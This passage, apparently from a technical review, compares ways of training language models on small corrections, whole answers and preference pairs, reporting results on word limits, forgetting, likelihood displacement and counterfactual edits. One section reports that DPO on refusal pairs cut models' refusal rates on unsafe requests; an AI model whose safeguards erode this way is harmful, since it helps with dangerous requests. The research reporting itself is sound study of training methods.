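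| Training | Trained instructions | Same instructions, new prompts | Unseen instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 21% | 2% | 61% |
| Whole edited traces | 40% | 57% | 5% | 61% |
| Edits only, collected once (offline) | 87% | 97% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits only, collected throughout (online) | 97% | 95% | 34% | 59% |
| Whole GPT-5 responses | 92% | 97% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 80% | 30% | 60% |

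Compliance carried over to new prompts almost completely. Those prompts were partly easier, since the untrained model already kept to the word limit in 81% of them and in none of the original ones. The pattern across methods also held for a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, on the instructions used in training. Training on offline edits produced 79% compliance, and training on online edits produced 96%.

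### Instructions the model never trained on

The unseen instructions required the model to put a draft answer between two tags, divide its reasoning into four labelled sections, or compare two approaches under set headings. All three depend on exact labels, as the disclaimer instruction does, so they somewhat resemble the training. A model could also use the right headings without seriously comparing the approaches.

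Even so, 68% is hard to explain if the model had learned only six separate rules. A plausible explanation is that it already knew how to follow such instructions in its answers, and the edits taught it to follow them in its reasoning too. A two-token edit can't teach much about labelled sections, but it may be enough to make the model act on an instruction it would otherwise ignore.

The online version learned something narrower than the offline version. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once online editing had fixed the model's most common mistakes, its new edits covered only the remaining mistakes in the six trained categories, while the offline edits still covered the full range of early mistakes. Online editing and reinforcement learning also kept a constant learning rate, while the other methods reduced theirs over time. Both constant-rate methods scored around 30% on unseen instructions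 and varied by about ten points between runs, so the schedule may account for some of the gap.

Removing the KL penalty from the offline version reduced compliance mostly on unseen instructions, where it fell from 68% to 30%. Compliance fell only from 87% to 85% on trained instructions and from 97% to 94% on new prompts, so a developer who tested only the trained instructions would have missed nearly all of the damage. The penalty keeps the model close to the original, but that can't produce compliance by itself, because the original followed these instructions only 2% of the time. The penalty seems to protect whatever general ability the edits bring into use.

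Yakovleva and colleagues found a limit to this kind of transfer in a further experiment. They used online edits to teach the model to draft an answer, check it against the prompt's constraint, and revise it if the check failed. The training prompts covered three kinds of constraint, such as forbidden words. On prompts with a single constraint of a trained kind, compliance rose from 85% to 96% when they asked the model to use this procedure. On other kinds, it fell from 93% to 91%, which is within the noise.

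The model used the procedure in 92% of responses, so it had learned the routine, but it checked its drafts poorly. It flagged and revised 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired only about one faulty draft in nine. Small edits may help a model use an ability it already has, but these edits did not give it a general ability to notice violations.

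### Same traces, different targets

Whole-trace training and offline editing used the same text, but compliance was 40% with whole-trace training and 87% with offline editing. In whole-trace training, the loss covers every token, and the model wrote nearly all of them itself. If a 1,000-token trace contains three two-token edits, the corrections make up 0.6% of the targets. The methods also differed in their use of a KL penalty, but offline editing without the penalty still did far better than whole-trace training in all three tests of compliance.

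*InT* (Yang, Bai et al., 2026) used a similar method to correct mathematical mistakes. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement. On 334 problems that it had failed 128 times each, continuing from the wrong step succeeded in 0.07% of attempts, and continuing from the replacement in 1.56%. Correcting one step could therefore make a long solution succeed, although it usually didn't.

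They then tested which parts of the corrected solutions to train on. The model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once when the training targets were the replacement step and the reasoning before the mistake. Leaving out the earlier reasoning reduced this to 162. Including everything after the replacement reduced it to 111.

The two studies agree that imitating the continuation is harmful, but they differ on the text before the correction. Yakovleva and colleagues leave it out of the loss. Yang and colleagues argue that unless training reinforces the earlier steps, the model may take a different route and make a mistake that the correction doesn't address. This risk matters more for a wrong step in a particular proof than for a stray comma, which needs the same correction wherever it appears. After training, the model assigned higher probability to suitable replacement steps on unseen problems,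 so it had not simply memorised the corrections.

### A word limit that the model almost never broke

Offline editing reached 99.9% compliance with the word limit, while training on the same traces in full produced 7%. If the model had learned to aim for the limit with some random error, as in the simple calculations earlier, it would have broken the limit about half the time.

The repair may explain this. The script cuts off any reasoning that passes the limit, so the target is a stop signal. When a trace needs only this edit, the loss excludes every word before the stop. That trace therefore trains the model to stop at the limit, but not to continue until then. If the model can't distinguish word 100 from word 70, it may become more likely to stop at both. Training on the whole trace counteracts this because every earlier word is also a target, which trains the model to continue.

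The model could then become far too brief, but the script guards against this by lengthening reasoning that is shorter than a fifth of the word limit. It removes the limit from the prompt, asks the model to continue from the same point, and uses that continuation to make an edit. This adds a lower limit that the user never asked for. The 99.9% therefore comes from edits at both the upper and lower limits, and the model could comply while staying well below the word limit.

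A model that complies with a word limit 99.9% of the time must leave a lot of slack unless it counts almost perfectly. With a 100-word limit and a typical error of 10 words, it would have to aim for about 69 words. A model that couldn't count at all, and had the same chance of stopping after each word, would have to average about 15.

But this is an inference, because Yakovleva and colleagues and the benchmark they used report whether the reasoning passed, not how long it was. No study seems to have measured slack before and after training on edits like these, though it would be easy to do. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan recorded the lengths of models' answers under five caps from 50 to 1,000 words. Taking the same measurements before and after training a model would show whether the edits had moved it towards the limit or away from it.

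Online editing might leave less slack than offline editing because, as violations become rare, more of the new word-limit edits would lengthen brief reasoning. On new prompts, models trained with online editing did comply with the word limit less often (91%, compared with 99% for offline editing), but the online results varied by about five points between runs.

Models trained on complete answers are more likely to end up at the boundary of a length limit, because they tend to copy the length of their targets. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on answers of a given average length, it was very hard to get a model to write at any other average length, whatever the prompt asked for. Training on whole answers trimmed to 100 words could therefore produce a model that writes about 100 words even when the prompt sets a different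 limit.

Training on complete answers can also teach a model to vary the length of its answers on request. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (Nishida and Ishiguro, 2026) trained models on 1,752 complete sentences that a larger model had written to fit a range of either 10–14 or 20–24 words. For the largest of the trained models, the share of descriptions within two words of the requested range rose from 53% to 98%. The test used the same two ranges as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models could keep to other lengths.

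### Answers in the model's own words

Small edits have another possible advantage, which is that the target remains mostly the model's own writing. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, proposed that models learn better from text that is already familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

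where $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In one test, GPT-4 paraphrased its own answers, changing the wording but keeping the reasoning. The small model Mistral 7B scored 30.3% after training on algebra answers with a perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on paraphrases with a perplexity of 4.7.

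They also tested a method they call minimum change. A small model answers a question, then GPT-4 copies the correct parts and alters the wrong parts as little as possible. The table compares training on these edited answers with training on GPT-4's own answers. Accuracy is the average over two sets of maths problems, two of programming problems and one of common-sense questions.

| Model trained | Training answers | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
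|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4's own | 3.81 | 46.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral's, edited | 2.47 | 46.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama's, edited | 3.51 | 46.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | GPT-4's own | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama's, edited | 2.75 | 33.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Mistral's, edited | 3.32 | 32.2% |

The edited answers worked about as well as GPT-4's own answers, although they were about a fifth shorter and GPT-4 often left mistakes in them. Mistral learned just as much from Llama's edited answers as from its own, even though its own were considerably more familiar to it, as measured by perplexity. Either perplexity is a crude measure of familiarity, or something else about the edited answers helped make up for their lower quality.

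Perplexity has known faults. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that repetitive or step-by-step text can have low perplexity even when the model would rarely write that way. To address this, they show the model one of its own answers to a different question before measuring the perplexity of the candidate text. Choosing training data by this measure gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, a small improvement over the 63.0% average of the available options.

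All of these tasks have right and wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about slack. They do suggest that a developer can train on lightly edited answers without losing much accuracy.

### What training on someone else's answers erased

Training on GPT-5's responses taught the model to comply nearly as well as training on edits did, but it reduced the model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 61% to 43%, even though Yakovleva and colleagues added a KL penalty on a separate set of general prompts to limit such damage. They attribute the loss to GPT-5 reasoning differently from Qwen.

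Other evidence supports that explanation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on reasoning generated by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen model forgot much less than the Gemma model, and on one difficult science test it even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

The link between forgetting and KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues found in their digit task offers a more general explanation. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. When both methods reached the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments, less than in the digit task.

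They also tested whether the advantage came from penalising wrong answers or from training on the model's own outputs. A model trained only on its own correct answers, sampled afresh as it changed, forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained with penalties for wrong answers, but only on text from other sources, forgot roughly as much as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage therefore came from training on the model's own outputs. This is encouraging for edits, since they leave most of the model's text unchanged.

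If this explanation is right, online edits should do less damage than offline ones, because they are made to the model's outputs as it changes. The olympiad scores of 59% for online edits and 57% for offline edits are consistent with this, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Training on whole edited traces did not lower the olympiad score, but it also taught the model much less, so the comparison isn't fair.

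KL divergence from the original model does not always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case where a model trained by reinforcement learning had a higher KL divergence than a fine-tuned model but kept more of its earlier skill. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but its simplified analysis shows that fine-tuning can forget less when the original model's outputs cluster around a single kind of answer. Developers should therefore test old abilities directly as well as measuring the divergence.

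### Do models learn to make small changes?

A model trained on minimal repairs might also learn a general habit of making minimal changes. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, studied this in programming, where models asked to fix a bug often rewrite code that already worked. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a bug that required changing only one line. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary changes by about a third.

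Zhu and colleagues put bugs into working programs, so they knew the smallest repair for each one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in four ways and tested each version on the kinds of bug seen in training and 20 other kinds. The table shows the share of programs fixed, followed by the excess edit. The excess edit is the fraction of the code the model changed minus the fraction the known repair changed, calculated only for repairs that worked. The last column is a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

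| Training | Seen bugs: fixed, excess | Unseen bugs: fixed, excess | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known minimal repairs | 93.2%, 0.002 | 45.8%, −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2%, 0.100 | 78.0%, 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference pairs (smallest over largest) | 75.2%, 0.021 | 78.7%, 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2%, 0.046 | 78.2%, 0.050 | 33.2% |

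Training on the known minimal repairs produced the clearest case of narrow compliance in these experiments. The model fixed nearly every familiar kind of bug but fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones, and its general programming score fell by almost half. When it fixed an unfamiliar bug, its changes were still tiny, and 21% of those fixes were smaller than the known repair. It may have learned to make small changes without learning which change to make. The figures can't confirm this because they cover only successful repairs, and a model that makes only tiny changes will succeed mainly on bugs that need only tiny changes.

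Supervised training doesn't fully explain why the known repairs transferred poorly. The second row also used supervised fine-tuning, but on repairs the model had written itself, and its success rate was nearly the same on seen and unseen bugs. This fits the results on forgetting and may explain why Yakovleva and colleagues' offline edits transferred so much better than the known repairs did here. However, training on its own repairs led the model to make larger edits, since even the smallest of those that worked usually changed more than necessary.

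Only reinforcement learning produced small edits on unseen bugs without damaging general ability. A working repair earned a reward of 0.1 minus its excess edit, and a failed one earned −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. Although all the training was in Python, the excess on real Java bugs also fell, from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs fixed stayed at about 7%.

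These models were given the broken program and were rewarded or trained for changing little of it. A model trained on trimmed answers is given only the prompt, with no earlier draft to preserve, so it has no obvious way to learn that the trimming was minimal. It could learn to change little if the training prompts included the faulty draft and a request to revise it.

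## What changes when the correction is paired with the output it replaced?

When a model is trained to imitate a 100-word repair, the training data doesn't include the 120-word answer it replaced. A preference pair contains both, so training can use the difference between them. Imitation moves the model towards the repaired answer, while comparison moves it in the direction from the violating answer to the repaired one and can continue past the repair, to answers shorter than 100 words.

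### A loss that rewards a growing gap

The usual method for training on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, write it in terms of a reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

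$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Both rewards start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the gap between the rewards reaches 2 and to 0.02 when it reaches 4. This is the logistic loss described earlier, applied to a gap in log probability instead of to slack, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

When DPO compares the two answers, any words they share at the start cancel out. If the repair cuts a 120-word answer off after word 100, only the choice between stopping there and writing the last 20 words remains. DPO then trains the model to stop but not to write the first 100 words, so the model may learn to stop early, as it may when it trains on edits alone.

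### Past the target

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how far the push can go using an easily counted feature, bold section headings. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on answers with different numbers of these headings, then counted how many it produced on new prompts.

| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
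| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to prefer three headings to two made it turn nearly every word into a heading, even though it had used about six headings before training. It learned to use more headings rather than to use three. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the difference within the pair must have caused the increase. Imitation training wasn't exact either, as the result for nine headings shows, but it never overshot its target by as much.

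If word limits work the same way, training on pairs in which a 100-word answer is preferred to a 120-word one could produce a model that writes 30 words. That would be the opposite of bare compliance, and the answers would probably be too short to be useful. But word limits may work differently, because they vary from prompt to prompt, whereas the heading pairs rewarded more headings whatever the prompt. A developer could add pairs in which the longer answer is better and still within its limit, so that the data doesn't always favor the shorter one.

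Geng and colleagues hypothesize that training on pairs of better and worse answers can improve a model even when both answers are worse than what it already writes. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from weaker models. Imitating the better answer in each pair lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger test, they trained an early version of Tülu 3 8B to prefer a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu preference data, which came from much stronger models.

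They also prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the student's weights have a similarity of 0.8 to the correct weights, one teacher's have 0.5, and a weaker teacher's have 0.3. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse, but the difference between the teachers still has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. That difference also contains the teachers' errors, which in high dimensions rarely line up with the student's own. These errors build up if training goes on too long, so the proof covers only a limited number of steps.

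A crude repair might therefore be good enough in a pair, provided it is clearly better than the answer it replaces. When Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from Qwen models of different sizes, the gains grew with the average difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

### Small revisions and anchored losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the two answers in a pair should differ only in what makes one of them better. Otherwise training can pick up any other difference, such as tone or layout. They used the same 32,000 prompts to build four sets of pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

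- Revised answers: the model's own answer, with GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it as the preferred answer. They call this method CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions.
- Own answers: two answers by the model, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing the better one.
- Other models' answers: pairs from an existing dataset, where about 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama.
- Unrelated stronger answers: the model's own answer, with a fresh answer by GPT-4 Turbo as the preferred one.

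They trained on each set with five objectives. Two were imitation of the preferred answers and DPO. The rest were anchored losses, which constrain the reward of each answer as well as the gap. The anchored loss APO-zero is

$$-\sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y^-)\big),$$

which pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. APO-down pushes both down, the rejected answer further, and suits a model that already writes better answers than the preferred ones. KTO-pair resembles APO-zero but replaces the fixed anchor at zero with one based on the model's KL divergence from the original.

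The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama began at 41.45%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 17 points higher.

| Pairs | Imitation | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers | 0.65 | 0.55 | 2.15 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| Own answers | 0.65 | 4.00 | 2.45 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| Other models' answers | −1.95 | 1.10 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
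| Unrelated stronger answers | 2.45 | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the first and last rows, but small revisions worked best with APO-zero and unrelated answers worked best with imitation. This supports the argument about irrelevant differences. An unrelated answer differs from Llama's in many ways, and a model trained to prefer one over the other can lower its loss by learning any of those differences. Imitation doesn't use the rejected answer, so it avoids this problem.

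These figures overstate the methods' typical gains, because each is the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training. Averaged over all the checkpoints, training on revised answers gained 2.93 points with APO-zero and lost 1.68 with DPO. On a later version of the test, the best gains were 5.95 points for APO-zero and 5.05 for DPO, so most of DPO's apparent disadvantage disappeared. APO-zero still had the higher average gain (4.39 points against 2.77).

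The 0.65 for imitating revisions may also be unreliable, because it and the averages behind it are identical to those for imitating the model's own answers, which suggests a copying error. On the later test, imitating revisions gained 2.70 points, compared with 5.05 for imitating unrelated answers. Models trained to imitate the revisions also wrote about 6,100 more characters per answer on another benchmark, so a problem other than the quality of the revisions may explain the smaller gain.

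The revisions also changed much of the text. On average, a revised answer and its original shared 43% of their tokens, measured as the overlap divided by the combined vocabulary. This was only slightly more than the 39% shared by two separate Llama answers to the same prompt. Turning an original into its revision took about 1,100 single-character changes on average, whereas Yakovleva and colleagues' edits were much smaller, at under two tokens each. GPT-4 Turbo was also instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement rather than fix a broken constraint, so the experiment measured general quality, not slack.

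Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a use of CLAIR that is closer to constraint following. The company used it to revise the preferred answers in its instruction-following data, and credits those revisions for its small models' strong scores on instruction-following tests. Those scores also depend on the rest of the models' training, so they don't measure how much the revisions contributed.

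D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that after training on the revised pairs, the model still gave the original answers a higher probability than the revisions. The loss allows this because its rewards measure how much training changes each answer's probability. Suppose a model is 1,000 times as likely to write a violating answer as its repair, and training cuts that to 10 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the violating answer is still 10 times as likely. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the model complies, so a developer has to sample new answers and check them.

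### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's can rise while both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to a tenth of what it was, the ratio rises fivefold. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

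A toy model with three possible one-word answers shows how it happens. Each word has a fixed positivity value: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". A word's score is a fixed baseline plus its positivity value multiplied by a number that represents the context. The context number starts at zero, and the baselines make "No" the most likely answer at first. The scores determine the probabilities, and training changes only the context number. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises that number because "No" is the more positive of the two, and raising it helps "Yes" most.

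| Increase in the context's number | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 23 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.4% | 76% | 63 |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises at every step, so the DPO loss keeps falling while the model shifts to the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models by training each one with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

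They then tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge preferred refusals to answers that helped. The models were already fairly cautious, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. On the training requests, DPO on these pairs cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two unsafe answers.

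Refusal rates rose instead of falling when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, as measured by the model's internal representations. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answers also raised refusal rates, but by less. A repair loop has an advantage here because one answer in each pair breaks the constraint and the other meets it. Its pairs are therefore more like a refusal matched with an unsafe answer than like two refusals, which tended to be more alike by this measure.

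Whether a small edit to the text is itself dangerous is less clear. Razin and colleagues report that earlier work by Pal and colleagues (2024) had blamed pairs with a small edit distance. In their own tests on two general preference datasets, edit distance didn't predict displacement. Their similarity score did. It adds up the model's internal vectors over every position in each answer, giving $H^+$ for the preferred answer and $H^-$ for the rejected one, and computes

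$$H^+ \cdot H^- - H^+ \cdot H^+.$$

A higher score went with a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. However, the two answers in each pair in these datasets were written separately, so even the most similar two may have differed far more than a minimal correction differs from the original output.

Every position in the 100-word version also occurs in the 120-word version, so $H^- = H^+ + E$, where $E$ is the sum over the extra words, and the trimmed answer's score reduces to $H^+ \cdot E$. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of such products between answers were positive for Llama 3 8B on one dataset, so a trimmed pair will usually score above zero. A repair that lengthens an answer scores $-H^+ \cdot E$, which will usually be negative. By this measure, trimming is riskier than adding. The shared words also cancel out of the loss, so DPO does not keep their probability up.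 This might be harmless for a word limit, if the lost probability goes to other short answers, but it might not be for a ban on dangerous content.

Displacement also helps explain why the anchored loss did well on small revisions. DPO and APO-zero push in exactly the same direction at the first training step but diverge later. Suppose the preferred answer's reward has fallen to −1 and the rejected answer's to −4. DPO still weights both answers equally, at 0.047. APO-zero weights the preferred answer by 0.197 and the rejected one by 0.018, so nearly all of its push goes toward making the preferred answer likely again. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, DPO's rewards started out high, like APO-zero's, and then fell, like APO-down's.

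Geng and colleagues also observed displacement. Training Tülu to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32-billion or 14-billion version made it worse, and both answers in each pair became less likely. They suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, making them less likely teaches the model to avoid good behaviour. This risk should be lower for a pair made from the model's own violation and a light repair.

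### Imitate the close calls?

Since DPO can go wrong on close pairs, a developer might use imitation for those and DPO for the rest. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call MixDPO, in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They measured closeness as the difference between the two answers' quality ratings. Training on 5,000 pairs with large differences worked better than training on 5,000 with small ones. MixDPO therefore applies DPO to pairs rated at least 0.5 apart, starting with the largest differences, then trains the model to imitate the preferred answers in the remaining 7,387 pairs.

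With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, MixDPO did worse, scoring 16.6% to DPO's 20.4%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut MixDPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut the rate to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

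Pang and colleagues sort pairs by the difference in rating between the two answers, which can be large even when the texts are nearly identical. Deleting one banned word can make a failing answer pass and raise its rating a lot if the rater cares about the ban, while two long essays with nothing in common can have the same rating. Many minimal repairs would therefore count as easy pairs and go to DPO, so Pang and colleagues' results don't establish that imitation is the safer choice for small edits.

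### Learning only what the editor changed

Classifiers offer older evidence about what a model learns from nearly identical texts. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A simple classifier trained on 1,700 of the original reviews correctly labelled 80% of new originals but only 51% of rewritten ones, about as good as guessing. It had relied partly on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which tend to appear in positive or negative reviews but don't determine their sentiment.

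The editors left such words alone, so the words appeared equally often in positive and negative versions, and classifiers trained on both versions stopped relying on them. This training also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. After training on 3,400 reviews, the language model BERT labelled 85.1% of Amazon product reviews correctly if the training set included both originals and rewrites, and 80.0% if it included only originals.

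The same mechanism can teach a model to ignore things that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that a woman is standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The second says that the two children are eating something, which follows. When an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, it no longer follows. A classifier trained on many such pairs may learn to rely only on the verb, and then wrongly judge that a sentence about three children eating also follows.

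Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, relevant features look irrelevant if no editor changes them. Under their assumptions, training on edited pairs is worse than training on ordinary examples unless the edited features carry more than about 77% of the relevant signal. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples with one type of edit at a time. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on different types of edit.

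| Training data | Insertions | Word swaps | Number changes | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Insertions only | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Word swaps only | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Phrase replacements only | 76.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but reduced it on the other three types, most of all on negations. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. On a reading-comprehension task, training on word swaps also transferred well, so training on one type of change doesn't always help with only that type.

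In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already found that 8,300 originals and edits worked no better on text from other sources than 8,300 ordinary examples. On a test that added a harmless "not" to each sentence, the edited data did worse than even the 1,700 originals alone. Joshi and He found a likely reason. Sentences containing a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals, so the edits had strengthened the misleading shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

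More varied edits seem to help. The edited data contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the same amount of ordinary data. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on text from other sources rose. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites that changed more of each review, and in some settings these worked better than minimal edits made by people.

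These experiments trained classifiers, which only have to label a text. But training a model to compare a violating answer with its repair uses the same kind of evidence, so it could produce the same blind spot. If every repair under a privacy rule replaces a patient's name but keeps the job title and village, those two details appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, and the pairs don't teach the model that they could identify someone. A developer could vary the repairs so that some remove the job title and others the village, though this would require larger edits.

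## Do corrections chosen by people teach more than the nearest fix?

An editor who knows that patients' names are banned to protect their privacy would probably remove their job titles and villages too. Corrections chosen by people can therefore contain information about aims that no automatic check measures.

But people also save effort, and they often stop editing once a text seems good enough. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) describes reviewers who checked 150 passages machine-translated from German to English, edited only 37, and judged the rest good enough. A human-chosen target can lie anywhere between the nearest compliant output and the best possible one.

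### Grammatical or fluent?

Grammar correction is a natural experiment, because researchers have collected both small and large corrections of the same sentences. *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." Changing "shorten" to "shortened" makes the sentence grammatical, but a fluent version would be "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us."

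In one study, experts and non-experts corrected about 1,300 sentences written by language learners under two instructions. One was to make each sentence grammatical with as few changes as possible, and the other was to make it read as if a native speaker had written it. Minimal edits took about two changes per sentence. Fluency edits took about four from experts and seven from non-experts.

Other people then ranked the results and placed both sets of fluency edits highest. On the scale the researchers inferred from these rankings, the original sentences scored −2.93, the experts' minimal edits 0.27 and their fluency edits 1.16. The experts' minimal edits achieved about 78% of the improvement from their fluency edits, with half the changes.

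The form that correctors fill in also affects what they change. For many older datasets, correctors had to give every error a code, such as "wrong verb tense". Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that this pushes people towards small errors that are easy to label, and away from sentences that merely sound odd.

People often don't rewrite awkward sentences even when they are free to. In *JFLEG*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) asked people to correct 1,511 sentences into natural, fluent English without making unnecessary changes. In a sample of 100, the correctors made fluency edits to only 38% of the awkward sentences, and 23% of the corrected sentences still sounded awkward.

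The automatic systems of the time were far more conservative. The four that Napoles and colleagues tested each made between one and five fluency corrections in the same 100 sentences. Their ranking also depended on the benchmark. A system tuned to a minimal-edit score came first on an older minimal-edit test, while the system that came first on JFLEG came third on the older test. The JFLEG leader edited more freely and changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences. When a learner wrote that advertisements made them buy things they hadn't planned to, it produced "First, please let me buy something bad." The systems differed in design as well as tuning, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training data.

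Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, found that current language models rewrite correct text when a prompt simply asks them to fix the errors. Telling the models to make minimal edits raised their precision, the share of their changes that matched the human corrections. It also lowered their recall, the share of the human corrections that they made, by 6 to 22 points. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 45% to 56% and recall fell from 47% to 28%. So a developer who uses a language model to make corrections won't get the nearest fix by default, and asking for it may leave many errors in place.

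People sometimes want minimal edits. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (2024) explains that such edits help learners express what they were trying to say, whereas a rewrite implies that they should say it differently and may discourage them.

### Learning from what people left alone

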